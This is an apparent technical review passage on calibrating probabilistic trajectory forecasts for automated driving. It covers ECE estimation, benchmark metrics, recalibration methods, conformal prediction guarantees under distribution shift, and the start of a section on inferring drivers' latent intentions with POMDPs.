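For a predicted path, the log-likelihood uses the probability density at the recorded position. Its value depends on the units, so it can only be compared meaningfully on the same data. It is also sensitive to confident mistakes. When an event occurs that the predictor gave a probability of 0.001, it lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as about 65 correct forecasts at 0.9.

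### How much to trust an ECE

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. If a model makes 500 forecasts of 0.82 and 500 of 0.98, and 90% of each group come true, a bin that contains both groups has an average forecast of 0.90, which matches the observed frequency. Putting the groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.08.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds fewer forecasts, so its observed frequency differs more from the true one by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE averages their absolute values. For forecasts near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated predictor will have an ECE of about 0.04 with 100 forecasts per bin and about 0.09 with 20. A published ECE of 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and independent cases.

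Sun and colleagues remove most of this bias. For each forecast, let u be the outcome minus the stated probability. Squaring the average u in a bin also counts the noise. They instead multiply the errors of different forecasts in the same bin, because the expected product of two independent errors is the square of the true gap:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m} \frac{1}{n_m - 1} \sum_{a \neq b} u_a u_b$$

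The inner sum runs over all pairs of different forecasts in bin m. The square root of T estimates a version of ECE that averages squared gaps. With 41 successes in 50 forecasts of 0.9, the raw gap is 0.08 but the corrected estimate is 0.058.

The 90% confidence interval starts as T plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the variation within and between bins. The interval is then adjusted so that it cannot go below zero, and so that it includes zero if T is too small to rule out perfect calibration. For the 1,000 forecasts at 0.9 alone, taking square roots gives an interval of about 0.056 to 0.097.

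Many researchers use the *bootstrap* instead, recomputing the ECE on random resamples of the test data to get an interval. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, these intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the interval from Sun and colleagues' own method was 0 to 8.3%. Their method assumes independent cases, so a tester of traffic forecasts would still have to avoid treating 20 forecasts for the same driver as 20 separate cases.

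Even a precise ECE is an average, and it weights each bin by the number of forecasts in it. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), a study of cameras that recognise what a car's driver is doing, points out that ECE can therefore give a different impression from a reliability diagram. A bin with few forecasts hardly affects ECE, even if it contains the cases in which a wrong probability would be most dangerous.

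### What the benchmarks measure

Most papers on traffic prediction report minADE and minFDE, the average and final distance between the recorded path and the closest of several predicted paths, usually six. Neither metric uses the probabilities assigned to those paths, so two predictors with the same six paths get the same score even if one gave the closest path a probability of 90% and the other gave it 1%. The miss rate, the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close, does not use them either. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) says of its own results that the closest of 20 predicted paths can get closer to the recorded path without the probabilities becoming better calibrated.

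The Argoverse benchmark's *brier-minFDE* measure takes the predicted probabilities into account. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) recommends it because planning depends on accurate confidence. The measure adds (1 − p)² to the distance between the closest predicted endpoint and the true one, where p is the probability the predictor gave that path. At a distance of 1 metre, a predictor scores 1.01 if it gave the path 90% and 1.81 if it gave it 10%.

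Despite its name, the added term is not a proper scoring rule when there are more than two modes. Suppose a driver goes straight with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.3 and stops with 0.2. A predictor that reports these true probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.400, but one that reports 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 has a lower penalty of 0.387. The full Brier score also penalises probability placed on the wrong modes. Without that part, the term rewards a predictor for overstating the likely modes and nearly ignoring the unlikely one.

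Waymo's benchmark ranks entries by *mean average precision* (mAP), which is calculated by gradually lowering a confidence threshold. At each step, precision is the share of predicted paths above the threshold that match the recording, and recall is the share of recordings that have a match above it. If several paths match, only the most confident one counts as correct. The score averages precision over the curve of precision against recall. In *ModeSeq*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that a predictor "must predict diverse trajectories with calibrated confidences to score high". In their 2026 follow-up, Zhou and colleagues use mAP as their main measure of confidence calibration and add a training penalty for wrongly ordered scores. *TrajFlow* (2025) also describes its loss for ranking paths as a way to improve calibration.

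The conclusion does not follow, because mAP depends only on the order of the scores. Cubing every score keeps the order the same, so the mAP does not change. In the example above, cubing turns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.729, 0.125 and 0.008 and raises the ECE from 0.07 to 0.23. Both papers also allow scores that do not sum to 1.

A high mAP is still valuable because it shows that the predictor separates likely from unlikely paths, both within and across scenes. If a predictor ranks paths well but gives bad probabilities, the probabilities are easy to correct. Correction cannot add the ability to separate paths where it is missing, as in the forecaster that always outputs 0.63.

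### Why the raw probabilities go wrong

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces poor mode probabilities to winner-takes-all training, which it shows resembles K-means, a method that divides data into clusters whether or not the divisions are real. Many predictors start with 64 candidate paths, and the training splits one manoeuvre among several of them. If ten nearly identical paths share a 60% chance of going straight, each gets about 6%. A single path for a right turn, with a 15% chance, then ranks above all of them. A planner that keeps only the top few paths could lose much of the probability of the most likely manoeuvre.

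Two proposed repairs leave the trained network unchanged. One merges nearby candidate paths and adds their probabilities. The other recomputes the probabilities after dividing credit for each recorded path among all the candidates that could plausibly have produced it, in proportion to how well each explains it. In a small artificial example with three true clusters, the three highest-ranked candidates missed one cluster after ordinary training but covered all three after the second repair. Both repairs improve the ranking and the usual distance errors, but a reliability diagram is still needed to check whether candidates given a 60% probability are correct about 60% of the time.

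Such diagrams exist for some traffic data, though mostly under favourable conditions. Argoverse 2, one of the datasets on which Marvi and colleagues tested their evidential network, combines recordings from six cities. If calibration is measured across all six together, overconfidence in one city could offset underconfidence in another. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trains pedestrian forecasts with a loss designed to improve calibration, and tests them on the remaining 30% of the same datasets to limit distribution shift. This isolates the effect of the loss, but doesn't test how well the forecasts would do at a crossing in a new city. Wang and colleagues list managing uncertainty across the whole vehicle as one of four requirements for usable predictors, and consider deployment in general understudied.

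### Correcting the probabilities

*Post-hoc recalibration* leaves the predictor unchanged and fits a function that converts its probabilities into better calibrated ones. The developer needs to fit this function on recorded outcomes that were not used in training, because a network is usually too confident on examples it was trained on.

*Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities. The developer picks the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out data. A T above 1 pulls forecasts towards even odds. In the running example, T = 1.45 turns 0.9 into the correct 0.82 and leaves 0.5 alone, but it moves 0.2 only to 0.28, when the observed frequency was 0.35. A single T cannot fully correct both the 0.9 and the 0.2 because the 0.2 needs a larger T.

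*Beta calibration* fits three numbers, a, b and c:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(a \ln p + b \ln(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For yes-or-no forecasts, temperature scaling is the special case of beta calibration with a = 1/T, b = −1/T and c = 0. Because beta calibration can set a, b and c separately, it can adjust high and low probabilities differently.

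*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the corrected probability should never fall as the stated probability rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. For example, if drivers yielded in 55% of 100 cases with a stated probability of 0.6 but in 50% of 100 cases with 0.7, it merges the two groups and assigns 52.5% to both. This can correct an error of almost any shape, but the reliability of each step depends on how many cases it is fitted to. With 100 cases, a frequency near one half is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

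*Venn-ABERS* prediction makes that uncertainty visible. It adds the new case to the calibration data twice, once as if the driver had yielded and once as if not, and repeats the isotonic regression each time, which gives two probabilities. If the relevant step contains 41 yields in 50 cases, they are 41/51 and 42/51, or 0.80 and 0.82. With 4 yields in 5 cases, they are 0.67 and 0.83. A standard formula combines each pair into one probability, 0.81 in the first example and 0.71 in the second, so a forecast based on little evidence moves towards one half.

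Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, compared three of these methods on forecasts of lane changes within four seconds, using drone recordings of German highways. They applied each to two simple predictors, a mixture of normal distributions and a set of decision trees.

| Correction | ECE, normal mixture | ECE, decision trees |
|---|---|---|
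| None | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.041 | 0.034 |

The corrections changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because ECE is an average, it can hide large errors in part of the probability range. The uncorrected decision trees had a fairly small ECE, yet drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted when the forecast was between 0.2 and 0.4. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that their successive video frames are not independent, so the formal guarantee of Venn-ABERS does not apply.

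They also tested on data in which lane changes were as common as lane keeping, although lane changes are rarer in real driving. If drivers changed lanes in only 5% of four-second periods, an 80% forecast of a lane change that was calibrated on the balanced data would correspond to a probability of about 17% on the road. The same problem arises when a predictor is moved to a city where drivers yield less often. A correction fitted to one mix of outcomes needs refitting, or at least reweighting, for another.

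Temperature scaling has a mixed record. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving study by Ozkan and colleagues in which it reduced ECE only from 0.043 to 0.038. Sun and colleagues found that it reduced the calibration error of a 100-class image classifier from 20.4% to 5.2%, though the confidence interval for the remaining error still excluded zero. *Matrix scaling*, which fits thousands of parameters instead of one, increased the error to 38.3%, probably because there was too little data to fit them.

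Unlike these methods, *covariance scaling* changes the ellipses around a predicted path. It multiplies every covariance matrix by one factor, s². Suppose a predictor's 90% ellipses contain only 75% of pedestrians. If the errors have a normal distribution, the right factor is 1.66, which lengthens each axis by 29%. The factor changes an ellipse's size but not its shape or direction, so it cannot correct an ellipse that allows for sideways drift when the real error is in walking speed. Developers can also fit a separate factor for each forecast time. Chugh and Dorn found that this made almost no difference once they had also applied conformal prediction, which already rescales the regions using past errors.

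### One correction for everyone

Suppose that the 1,000 forecasts of yielding at 0.9 concerned three kinds of road user. A global correction changes all of them to 0.82, which is right on average:

| Road user | Forecasts | Observed frequency | Error at 0.9 | Error after correction to 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 700 | 0.82 | 0.08 too high | none |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 0.93 | 0.03 too low | 0.11 too low |
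| Cyclists | 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 too high | 0.22 too high |

After recalibration, the reliability diagram for all road users combined looks perfect, but the estimates for pedestrians are less well calibrated than before. For cyclists, a planner that uses the corrected figure will assign an 82% probability to giving way, when only 60% do. Recalibration has also removed the overall error that might have prompted someone to investigate further.

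These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that predictors are less reliable for uncommon road users. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) reports that, for predictors trained mostly on vehicles, a rule-based fallback improved forecasts most for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and hardly at all for vehicles. Its score combines position error with stated probability, so it does not show how much of the gain came from calibration. In the driver-monitoring study, the uncorrected models' probabilities for rare activities were too high at every confidence level.

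Miss rates also differ by type of road user. In the best single-road-user entry that Zhou and colleagues submitted to Waymo's benchmark, none of the six predicted paths matched the recorded one for 8% of pedestrians, 11% of vehicles and 17% of cyclists. If a predictor with those miss rates gave its six paths probabilities that summed to 1, it would leave no probability for all six being wrong. The total probability of a match would then be 17 percentage points too high for cyclists and 8 too high for pedestrians, so no single factor would correct both.

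Calibration also depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) plots separate reliability diagrams for pedestrian forecasts 0.44, 1.48 and 2.52 seconds ahead. The uncorrected forecasts were better calibrated at the longer times, so a temperature that suits the shortest forecasts would overcorrect the longest.

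Separate corrections for each group solve this only with enough data. A sample of 100 cyclists, as in the table, gives their true frequency only to within about 10 percentage points. Splitting 1,000 forecasts by three kinds of road user, three forecast times and six cities leaves an average of fewer than 20 per group, far too few for isotonic regression. A developer might then fit one temperature for each kind of road user and use the more flexible methods only for cars.

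Separate forecasts for each road user, even if perfectly calibrated, don't show how the road users' choices depend on one another. To check the calibration of a joint predictor, a tester has to build the reliability diagram from the probabilities it assigns to whole scenes, and count a predicted scene as correct only if every road user in it behaved as predicted.

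## What does conformal prediction guarantee in traffic?

Recalibration can bring a predictor's probabilities close to observed frequencies, but it offers no guarantee about the next scene. *Conformal prediction* provides one by drawing a region around each new forecast, sized from past errors so that the regions contain the true outcome at a rate the developer chooses in advance. It works with any predictor and any distribution of errors. But the rate is an average over many scenes, and it holds only if new scenes resemble the old ones. That is hard to ensure in city traffic, partly because people respond to how the ego vehicle drives.

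### From past errors to a region

In the most common version, *split* conformal prediction, the developer keeps some recordings out of training and uses them only for calibration. Suppose there are K recorded left turns (K counts scenes here, not modes) and the developer accepts a miss rate of e. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the predictor on each recording and compute a *score* for how wrong it was, such as the distance in metres between the oncoming car's predicted and actual positions three seconds later.
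2. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score with rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it q.
4. In a new scene, include every outcome whose score would be at most q. With the distance score, this gives a circle of radius q around the predicted position.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the true outcome is in the set}) \;\ge\; 1 - e$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that this guarantee holds whichever algorithm produced the forecasts. A bad predictor makes larger errors, so its circles are larger.

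The condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the K old scenes and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores. With 19 old scenes, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so a circle with the largest past error as its radius will contain the car in 95% of cases.

Scenes drawn independently from the same traffic are exchangeable, but successive frames of one drive are not.

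### How many scenes a guarantee takes

If K is too small, the rank in step 3 exceeds K and no score has that rank. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets q to infinity in that case, which makes the region the whole plane. To avoid this, K must be at least 1/e − 1, so 95% coverage requires 19 scenes and a miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999. At these minimum sizes, q is the largest error in the calibration data, so a single unusual recording or tracking fault can determine the size of every region.

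The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of the coverage from a single calibration set, assuming independent scenes and scores without ties. For K = 999 and e = 0.05, this distribution is Beta(950, 50), with mean 0.95 and standard deviation about 0.007. For K = 19, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.048, and roughly one calibration set in seven gives coverage below 90%.

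A developer who wants confidence in the one set at hand can choose a higher rank. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives the exact relation from the binomial distribution. With 999 scenes, taking roughly the 965th score instead of the 950th gives at least 95% coverage with 99% confidence. The minimum number of scenes rises too:

| Accepted miss rate | Scenes needed on average | Scenes needed for 99% confidence |
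|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 4.6 million |

These are numbers for misses, not crashes, since a road user can leave the predicted region without coming near the ego vehicle.

### Eight road users over eight seconds

A planner that looks eight seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, with eight road users nearby, relies on 8 × 80 = 640 predicted positions. One way to keep the chance of any miss below 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the positions, which allows each a miss rate of 0.05/640, or about 0.008%. Calibration then needs at least 12,799 scenes, because 1/e is now 12,800.

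Equal division works no matter how the errors depend on one another, but it makes the regions larger than necessary when errors occur together, because it counts a single event, such as a driver braking late, as dozens of separate risks. Lützow and colleagues describe these regions as often highly conservative.

The alternative is to give each scene a single score, the largest error over all road users and all times. If the largest error is within the threshold, so are the other 639, and 19 scenes are again enough for 95%. This works even if the scenes contain different numbers of road users. However, an error of 5 metres is ordinary for a prediction eight seconds ahead and very unusual for one half a second ahead, so using the unscaled maximum would give the same huge circle at both times. Developers can avoid this by first dividing each error by the typical error for predictions that far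 ahead, estimated from separate recordings.

With the worst-error score, the guarantee covers the oncoming car and the pedestrian together without a model of how their choices depend on each other. However, the prediction set does not capture that dependence, because it contains every combination of positions within the two regions. This includes the combination in which both go at once, even if one of them always waits.

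The choice of score also determines the shape of the region. The ellipses that Chugh and Dorn rescale fit poorly when the oncoming car will either go straight on or turn right, because they also cover the space between the two paths. Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, instead measure the error from the closest mode, which produces a box around each mode. The boxes' edges were a half to a third as long as those of a standard conformal region. The total area may not shrink as much, because eight separate boxes with edges half as long would cover twice the area of the single region.

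*Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (Chen, Bhadani and Head, 2024) considers a left turn in which a large truck hides an oncoming car. The basic procedure in the paper sets a separate threshold for each forecast time and coordinate, and calibrates on individual road users. A 95% guarantee of this kind covers one coordinate of one road user at one moment, which is far weaker than a guarantee for the whole turn. It also applies only to road users that the sensors have detected. Because calibration cannot produce a region for a car that is missing from the input, Chen and colleagues add data from roadside cameras.

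### What an average can hide

Suppose 2% of left turns are conflicts, in which both the oncoming driver and the ego vehicle try to go. If the prediction regions contain the true outcome in 96% of routine turns but only 40% of conflicts, average coverage is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 40% = 94.9%. Few tests could distinguish this from the guaranteed 95%, yet the regions miss the true outcome in 60% of conflicts, the cases for which the planner needs them.

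*Marginal* coverage is the average across situations, and the term is unrelated to marginal prediction. *Conditional* coverage means reaching at least 95% in each situation. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's intervals could have 95% marginal coverage but be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Traffic scenes practically never repeat exactly, and no finite amount of data can rule out that people behave differently in a scene with no exact precedent. To guarantee 95% coverage in such a scene, a method would have to output an infinitely large region at least 95% of the time. If the forecast is instead a choice between yielding and going, the set would have to contain each answer at least 95% of the time, however implausible.

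A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all scenes. A simple way to achieve this is to raise average coverage to 1 − eδ, where e is the miss rate allowed in each group. With e = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, that is 99.9%. Even if all the misses fell in a single group with 2% of the scenes, its miss rate would be 0.001/0.02 = 5%. The prediction regions would be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size.

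How much this matters depends on how erratic traffic is. The proofs allow behaviour to change abruptly between nearly identical scenes. If behaviour is assumed to vary smoothly, predictors can approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. A good predictor may therefore come close to conditional coverage in real traffic, but the calibration data alone are not enough to prove it.

The most practical approach is to choose the groups in advance and calibrate separately within each one. Vovk shows that the guarantee then holds within each group. If conflicts are 2% of turns, about 950 recorded turns will contain the 19 conflicts needed for 95% coverage. The regions for routine turns can stay at their ordinary size, whereas aiming for 99.9% coverage everywhere would enlarge them.

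However, the ego vehicle cannot identify beforehand which turns will become conflicts, so the developer can define categories by warning signs that the vehicle can observe, such as a short gap or a fast oncoming car. Vovk's method also allows categories based on the outcome. If 95% of oncoming drivers yield, a set that always contains only "yields" has 95% coverage but is wrong about every driver who goes. To prevent this, the program can compare each candidate outcome with past cases of that outcome. It leaves out "goes" only if the predictor gives going a lower probability than it gave in about 95% of the cases in which the driver went. The set then includes "goes" for at least 95% of drivers who go. A developer could demand 99% for going and accept 80% for yielding, because wrongly ruling out going is more dangerous. Many sets will then contain both outcomes, and the planner will have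 to decide under uncertainty.

Some methods go beyond fixed categories, though each requires someone to decide which differences between scenes matter. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition in which coverage errors must average to zero after weighting by a function of the input. A function that is 1 for scenes with a cyclist and 0 otherwise gives coverage for cyclists, and a function that rises with speed gives more weight to fast traffic. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions. Barber and colleagues consider groups of mutually similar scenes and show that the guarantee becomes harder to achieve as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

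In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated separately for four kinds of driving in nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. Their regions extend along and across the lane. They used a statistical model of how errors at different times depend on each other, rather than dividing the error budget equally. Coverage here means the road user stayed inside the region at every time step.

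| Scenario | Coverage for targets of 80%, 90% and 95% | Average area for the same targets (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 96.9%, 99.0% | 29, 96, 529 |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 84.8%, 92.8%, 96.5% | 41, 118, 390 |
| Lane changes | 82.7%, 88.3%, 93.7% | 69, 233, 657 |
| Intersections | 83.0%, 91.6%, 95.8% | 303, 691, 1,313 |

(Shu and colleagues label the pick-up and drop-off scenes "roundabout".)

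The lane-change regions narrowly missed the two higher coverage targets, while those for normal driving were larger than necessary. At intersections, the regions met all three targets, but at 95% they averaged 1,313 square metres, equal to a square 36 metres on each side. A planner would have to allow for an even larger area, because this figure is an average per predicted mode, and the test counted a forecast as correct if the region around any one mode contained the whole path. The planner does not know which mode will turn out right, so it has to allow for all of them. The intersection category also mixes right turns, protected turns and other manoeuvres, so coverage could still be poor in unprotected left turns.

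Shu and colleagues also estimated how long each forecast stays usable, using a risk score that rises as the prediction region widens. At intersections, an eight-second forecast stayed usable for 1.1 seconds at 80% coverage and for half a second at 95%. Their cut-off for the score is a matter of judgement, but a left turn takes several seconds, so a statistically valid region can still be of little use for planning one.

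### When traffic changes after calibration

A new city, the start of the school term or a software update can break exchangeability. Suppose errors along the lane follow a normal distribution, and the developer has calibrated an interval to cover 95% of them. If the errors grow by 30%, coverage falls to about 87%.

*Adaptive* methods respond by adjusting the regions during the drive. After each forecast, the program checks whether the outcome fell inside the region and updates a number θ that controls its width:

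$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \xi\,(\text{miss} - e)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside and 0 otherwise, and ξ sets the size of the adjustment. With e = 0.05, a miss raises θ by 0.95ξ and a success lowers it by 0.05ξ, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in 20 falls outside.

*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use this in traffic. It uses the predictor Trajectron++ to forecast how each road user will accelerate and turn. A simple regression converts the predictor's uncertainty into a range of likely errors, and the adaptive rule widens or narrows that range. A *reachability* calculation then finds all the positions the road user could reach if its acceleration and turning stay within that range of the forecast, which excludes physically impossible movements.

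The aim was for all three of the nearest road users to stay inside their regions 95% of the time. Muthali and colleagues compared their method with reachable regions that had no conformal correction and with an earlier system based on split conformal prediction. On 100 scenes from nuScenes, the results were:

| Method | Coverage after 0.5, 1.5 and 3 seconds | Area after 0.5, 1.5 and 3 seconds (m²) |
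|---|---|---|
| No conformal correction | 92.6%, 81.6%, 90.2% | 57, 886, 4,285 |
| Split conformal | 100%, 100%, 96.8% | 425, 683, 1,814 |
| Adaptive, with reachability | 96.4%, 96.8%, 98.5% | 39, 462, 3,713 |

The uncorrected regions were larger than the adaptive ones and missed more often. On Waymo's data, the adaptive regions had similar coverage, which fell from 99.7% after half a second to 96.5% after three seconds as their area grew from 61 to 3,885 square metres. The small early regions leave the planner room to start moving, but a region of almost 4,000 square metres can cover an entire junction.

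Muthali and colleagues divided the error budget by assuming that road users act independently of one another, given what has happened so far. This allows each of the three road users a miss rate of 1.70%. The assumption is doubtful at a junction where a driver and a pedestrian are watching each other. It also barely raises the allowed miss rate, because splitting the budget into three equal parts allows 1.67% without assuming independence.

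An adaptive method does not require exchangeable data, but it guarantees only that the long-run miss rate approaches the chosen rate as the number of forecasts grows. If the chosen rate were 5%, a program could meet this guarantee by predicting the whole road in 19 of every 20 forecasts and nothing in the other. Muthali and colleagues calibrated on the first 13 seconds of each nuScenes scene, or about 26 time steps. At a miss rate of 1.7%, one would expect fewer than one miss per road user in that time, so the method had few misses to adjust to. It also reacts only after a miss, which may be too late to prevent a collision.

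*Robust* methods enlarge the regions beforehand. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) argue in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that if the change can raise any score by at most M, a threshold of q + M preserves the original coverage. With q = 2 metres and M = 0.5, the radius becomes 2.5 metres. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the evidence for M. They study teams of cooperating robots and derive M from the robots' known dynamics and software. Nobody has equations like these for how drivers in a new city will behave, so a developer would have to estimate M from data or assume it.

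### When the ego vehicle causes the change

Using a conformal threshold in a planner can also invalidate the guarantee, because it can change how other drivers behave. Suppose a developer records left turns made by a vehicle that keeps no extra distance from the predicted positions of others, and calculates a threshold of 3 metres. Once the planner keeps 3 metres from every predicted position, the vehicle waits in some scenes where it used to turn, and oncoming drivers who used to brake now continue. The calibration data then describe interactions that no longer take place. Binny and Dixit call this an *endogenous distribution shift*. Tests against recorded traffic, including the planning test by Muthali and colleagues, cannot reveal it because the other road users replay recorded movements instead of reacting to the vehicle.

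Binny and Dixit's solution is to repeat the calibration. The vehicle drives with the current thresholds, the developer records how others respond, and conformal prediction gives a new threshold q̂ for each forecast time. To avoid sudden changes, the planner moves only part of the way towards it:

$$q_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,q_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\hat{q}$$

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and was 0.8 or 0.9 in the main experiments. The developer repeats the cycle until the thresholds hardly change. The thresholds then match the traffic that results from using them.

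This works if the cycle is a *contraction*, which means that each round shrinks differences instead of amplifying them. Binny and Dixit's condition is

$$L_{\text{MPC}} \cdot L_{\text{CP}} < 1$$

The planner uses model predictive control (MPC). L_MPC limits how much the traffic changes when the planner's threshold changes by a given amount, and L_CP limits how much the calculated threshold changes when the traffic does. Suppose, ignoring the smoothing, that every extra metre of distance reduces the required threshold by half a metre. Starting from zero, the thresholds might be 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 metres, approaching 2 metres. If each extra metre reduced the required threshold by 1.2 metres, each swing would be a fifth larger than the last.

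City traffic may not meet the condition. Binny and Dixit justify the limit on L_MPC for planners whose behaviour changes gradually, but at a left turn a few extra centimetres can switch the ego vehicle from going to waiting. Averaging over many scenes smooths out some of these switches, since they happen at different thresholds. They also argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But if the forecast is off by 1 metre in 95.5% of turns and by 10 metres in the other 4.5%, when the driver does the opposite of what was predicted, the 95% threshold is 1 metre. If one more driver in a hundred does the opposite, the threshold jumps to 10 metres, although the average error rises by only 9 centimetres. Forecasts with distinct modes can easily produce errors like these.

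Binny and Dixit tested the method by simulating vehicles crossing a circular area, mostly heading for opposite sides. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle used conformal regions, and the accepted miss rate was 15%. With three, all the vehicles did, and the accepted rate was 10%. They compared calibrating once on 1,000 recorded interactions with calibrating in four rounds of 250. Another version also retrained the predictor in each round. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there was no collision.

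| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Positions outside the region | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No regions | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two | One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three | No regions | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three | One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
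| Three | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

One calibration produced prediction regions that were far too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the same calibration produced regions that were too small, and 40% of positions fell outside them instead of the intended 10%. A developer therefore cannot compensate by adding a fixed safety margin without first finding out whether the shift makes the regions too large or too small.

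Repeated calibration solved the problem for two vehicles. For three, it narrowly missed its target unless Binny and Dixit also retrained the predictor, and its success rate was no better than that of a single calibration. When they ran more rounds without retraining, the thresholds began to move apart again. That should not happen if the cycle is a contraction, so it probably isn't one in this setting, though random variation between batches of 250 interactions may have contributed. The three-vehicle test also more closely resembles a street where several companies run automated cars, each recalibrating in response to the others.

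Cherenson and Panagou also point out that proving the thresholds eventually converge does not prove coverage after each update. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, 71% of positions fell outside the regions after the first round and 27% after the second. A developer could hardly run those rounds on public streets, and if they take place in simulation, the final thresholds fit the simulated drivers. Cherenson and Panagou preserve coverage in every round by adding a bound on how much each update can raise the scores. They can calculate that bound for their robots, but for the driver of an oncoming car it would have to come from a model of how people respond to automated vehicles.

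## Can a vehicle infer traits and intentions it cannot observe?

Whether an oncoming driver lets the ego vehicle turn depends on the driver's temperament, attention and plans, none of which a sensor can measure. The ego vehicle can estimate them from how the driver's car moves, and in simulation such estimates have made driving safer and quicker. But much of that movement fits several explanations equally well, and the driver's reaction to the ego vehicle is often the best evidence. The estimates are also hard to check, because traffic recordings almost never show what people intended.

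### Traits, conditions and intentions

A *trait* such as aggressiveness stays with a driver from one trip to the next. A *condition* such as inattention can begin and end within seconds. An *intention*, such as yielding to the ego vehicle, concerns a single manoeuvre, and the driver can abandon it at any moment. An aggressive driver intends to yield less often, and a driver reading a message may have no intention towards the ego vehicle.

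Evidence about a driver's traits stays useful longer than evidence about their attention. If the oncoming driver was tailgating a block earlier, that is still evidence of aggressiveness at the junction, but a driver who was looking at the road two seconds ago may be looking at a phone now.

*Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022) simulates a driver's lasting tendency to become distracted separately from whether the driver is distracted at a given moment. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) separates a driver's intention, such as changing lanes, from the style of carrying it out. Its planner treats both as fixed, which is reasonable for a style but less so for an intention.

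### From movement to belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) list its elements in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*. At the left turn, the *state* contains everyone's position and speed plus the latent states of the other road users. The *actions* are the ego vehicle's options, such as waiting or going, and a *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *reward* weighs progress against danger, and a *discount factor* makes later rewards count for less. The vehicle receives only *observations*, and an *observation model* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

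The vehicle therefore acts on its belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule. If z is the other driver's latent state and o is the latest observation, the new belief is

$$b_{\text{new}}(z') = \frac{p(o \mid z')\,\sum_{z} p(z' \mid z)\, b_{\text{old}}(z)}{\sum_{z''} p(o \mid z'')\,\sum_{z} p(z'' \mid z)\, b_{\text{old}}(z)}$$

The sum over z carries the old belief forward and allows for a change in intention. The factor p(o | z′) is the probability of the observation if the latent state is z′. This probability also depends on the positions of all road users and the ego vehicle's last action. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

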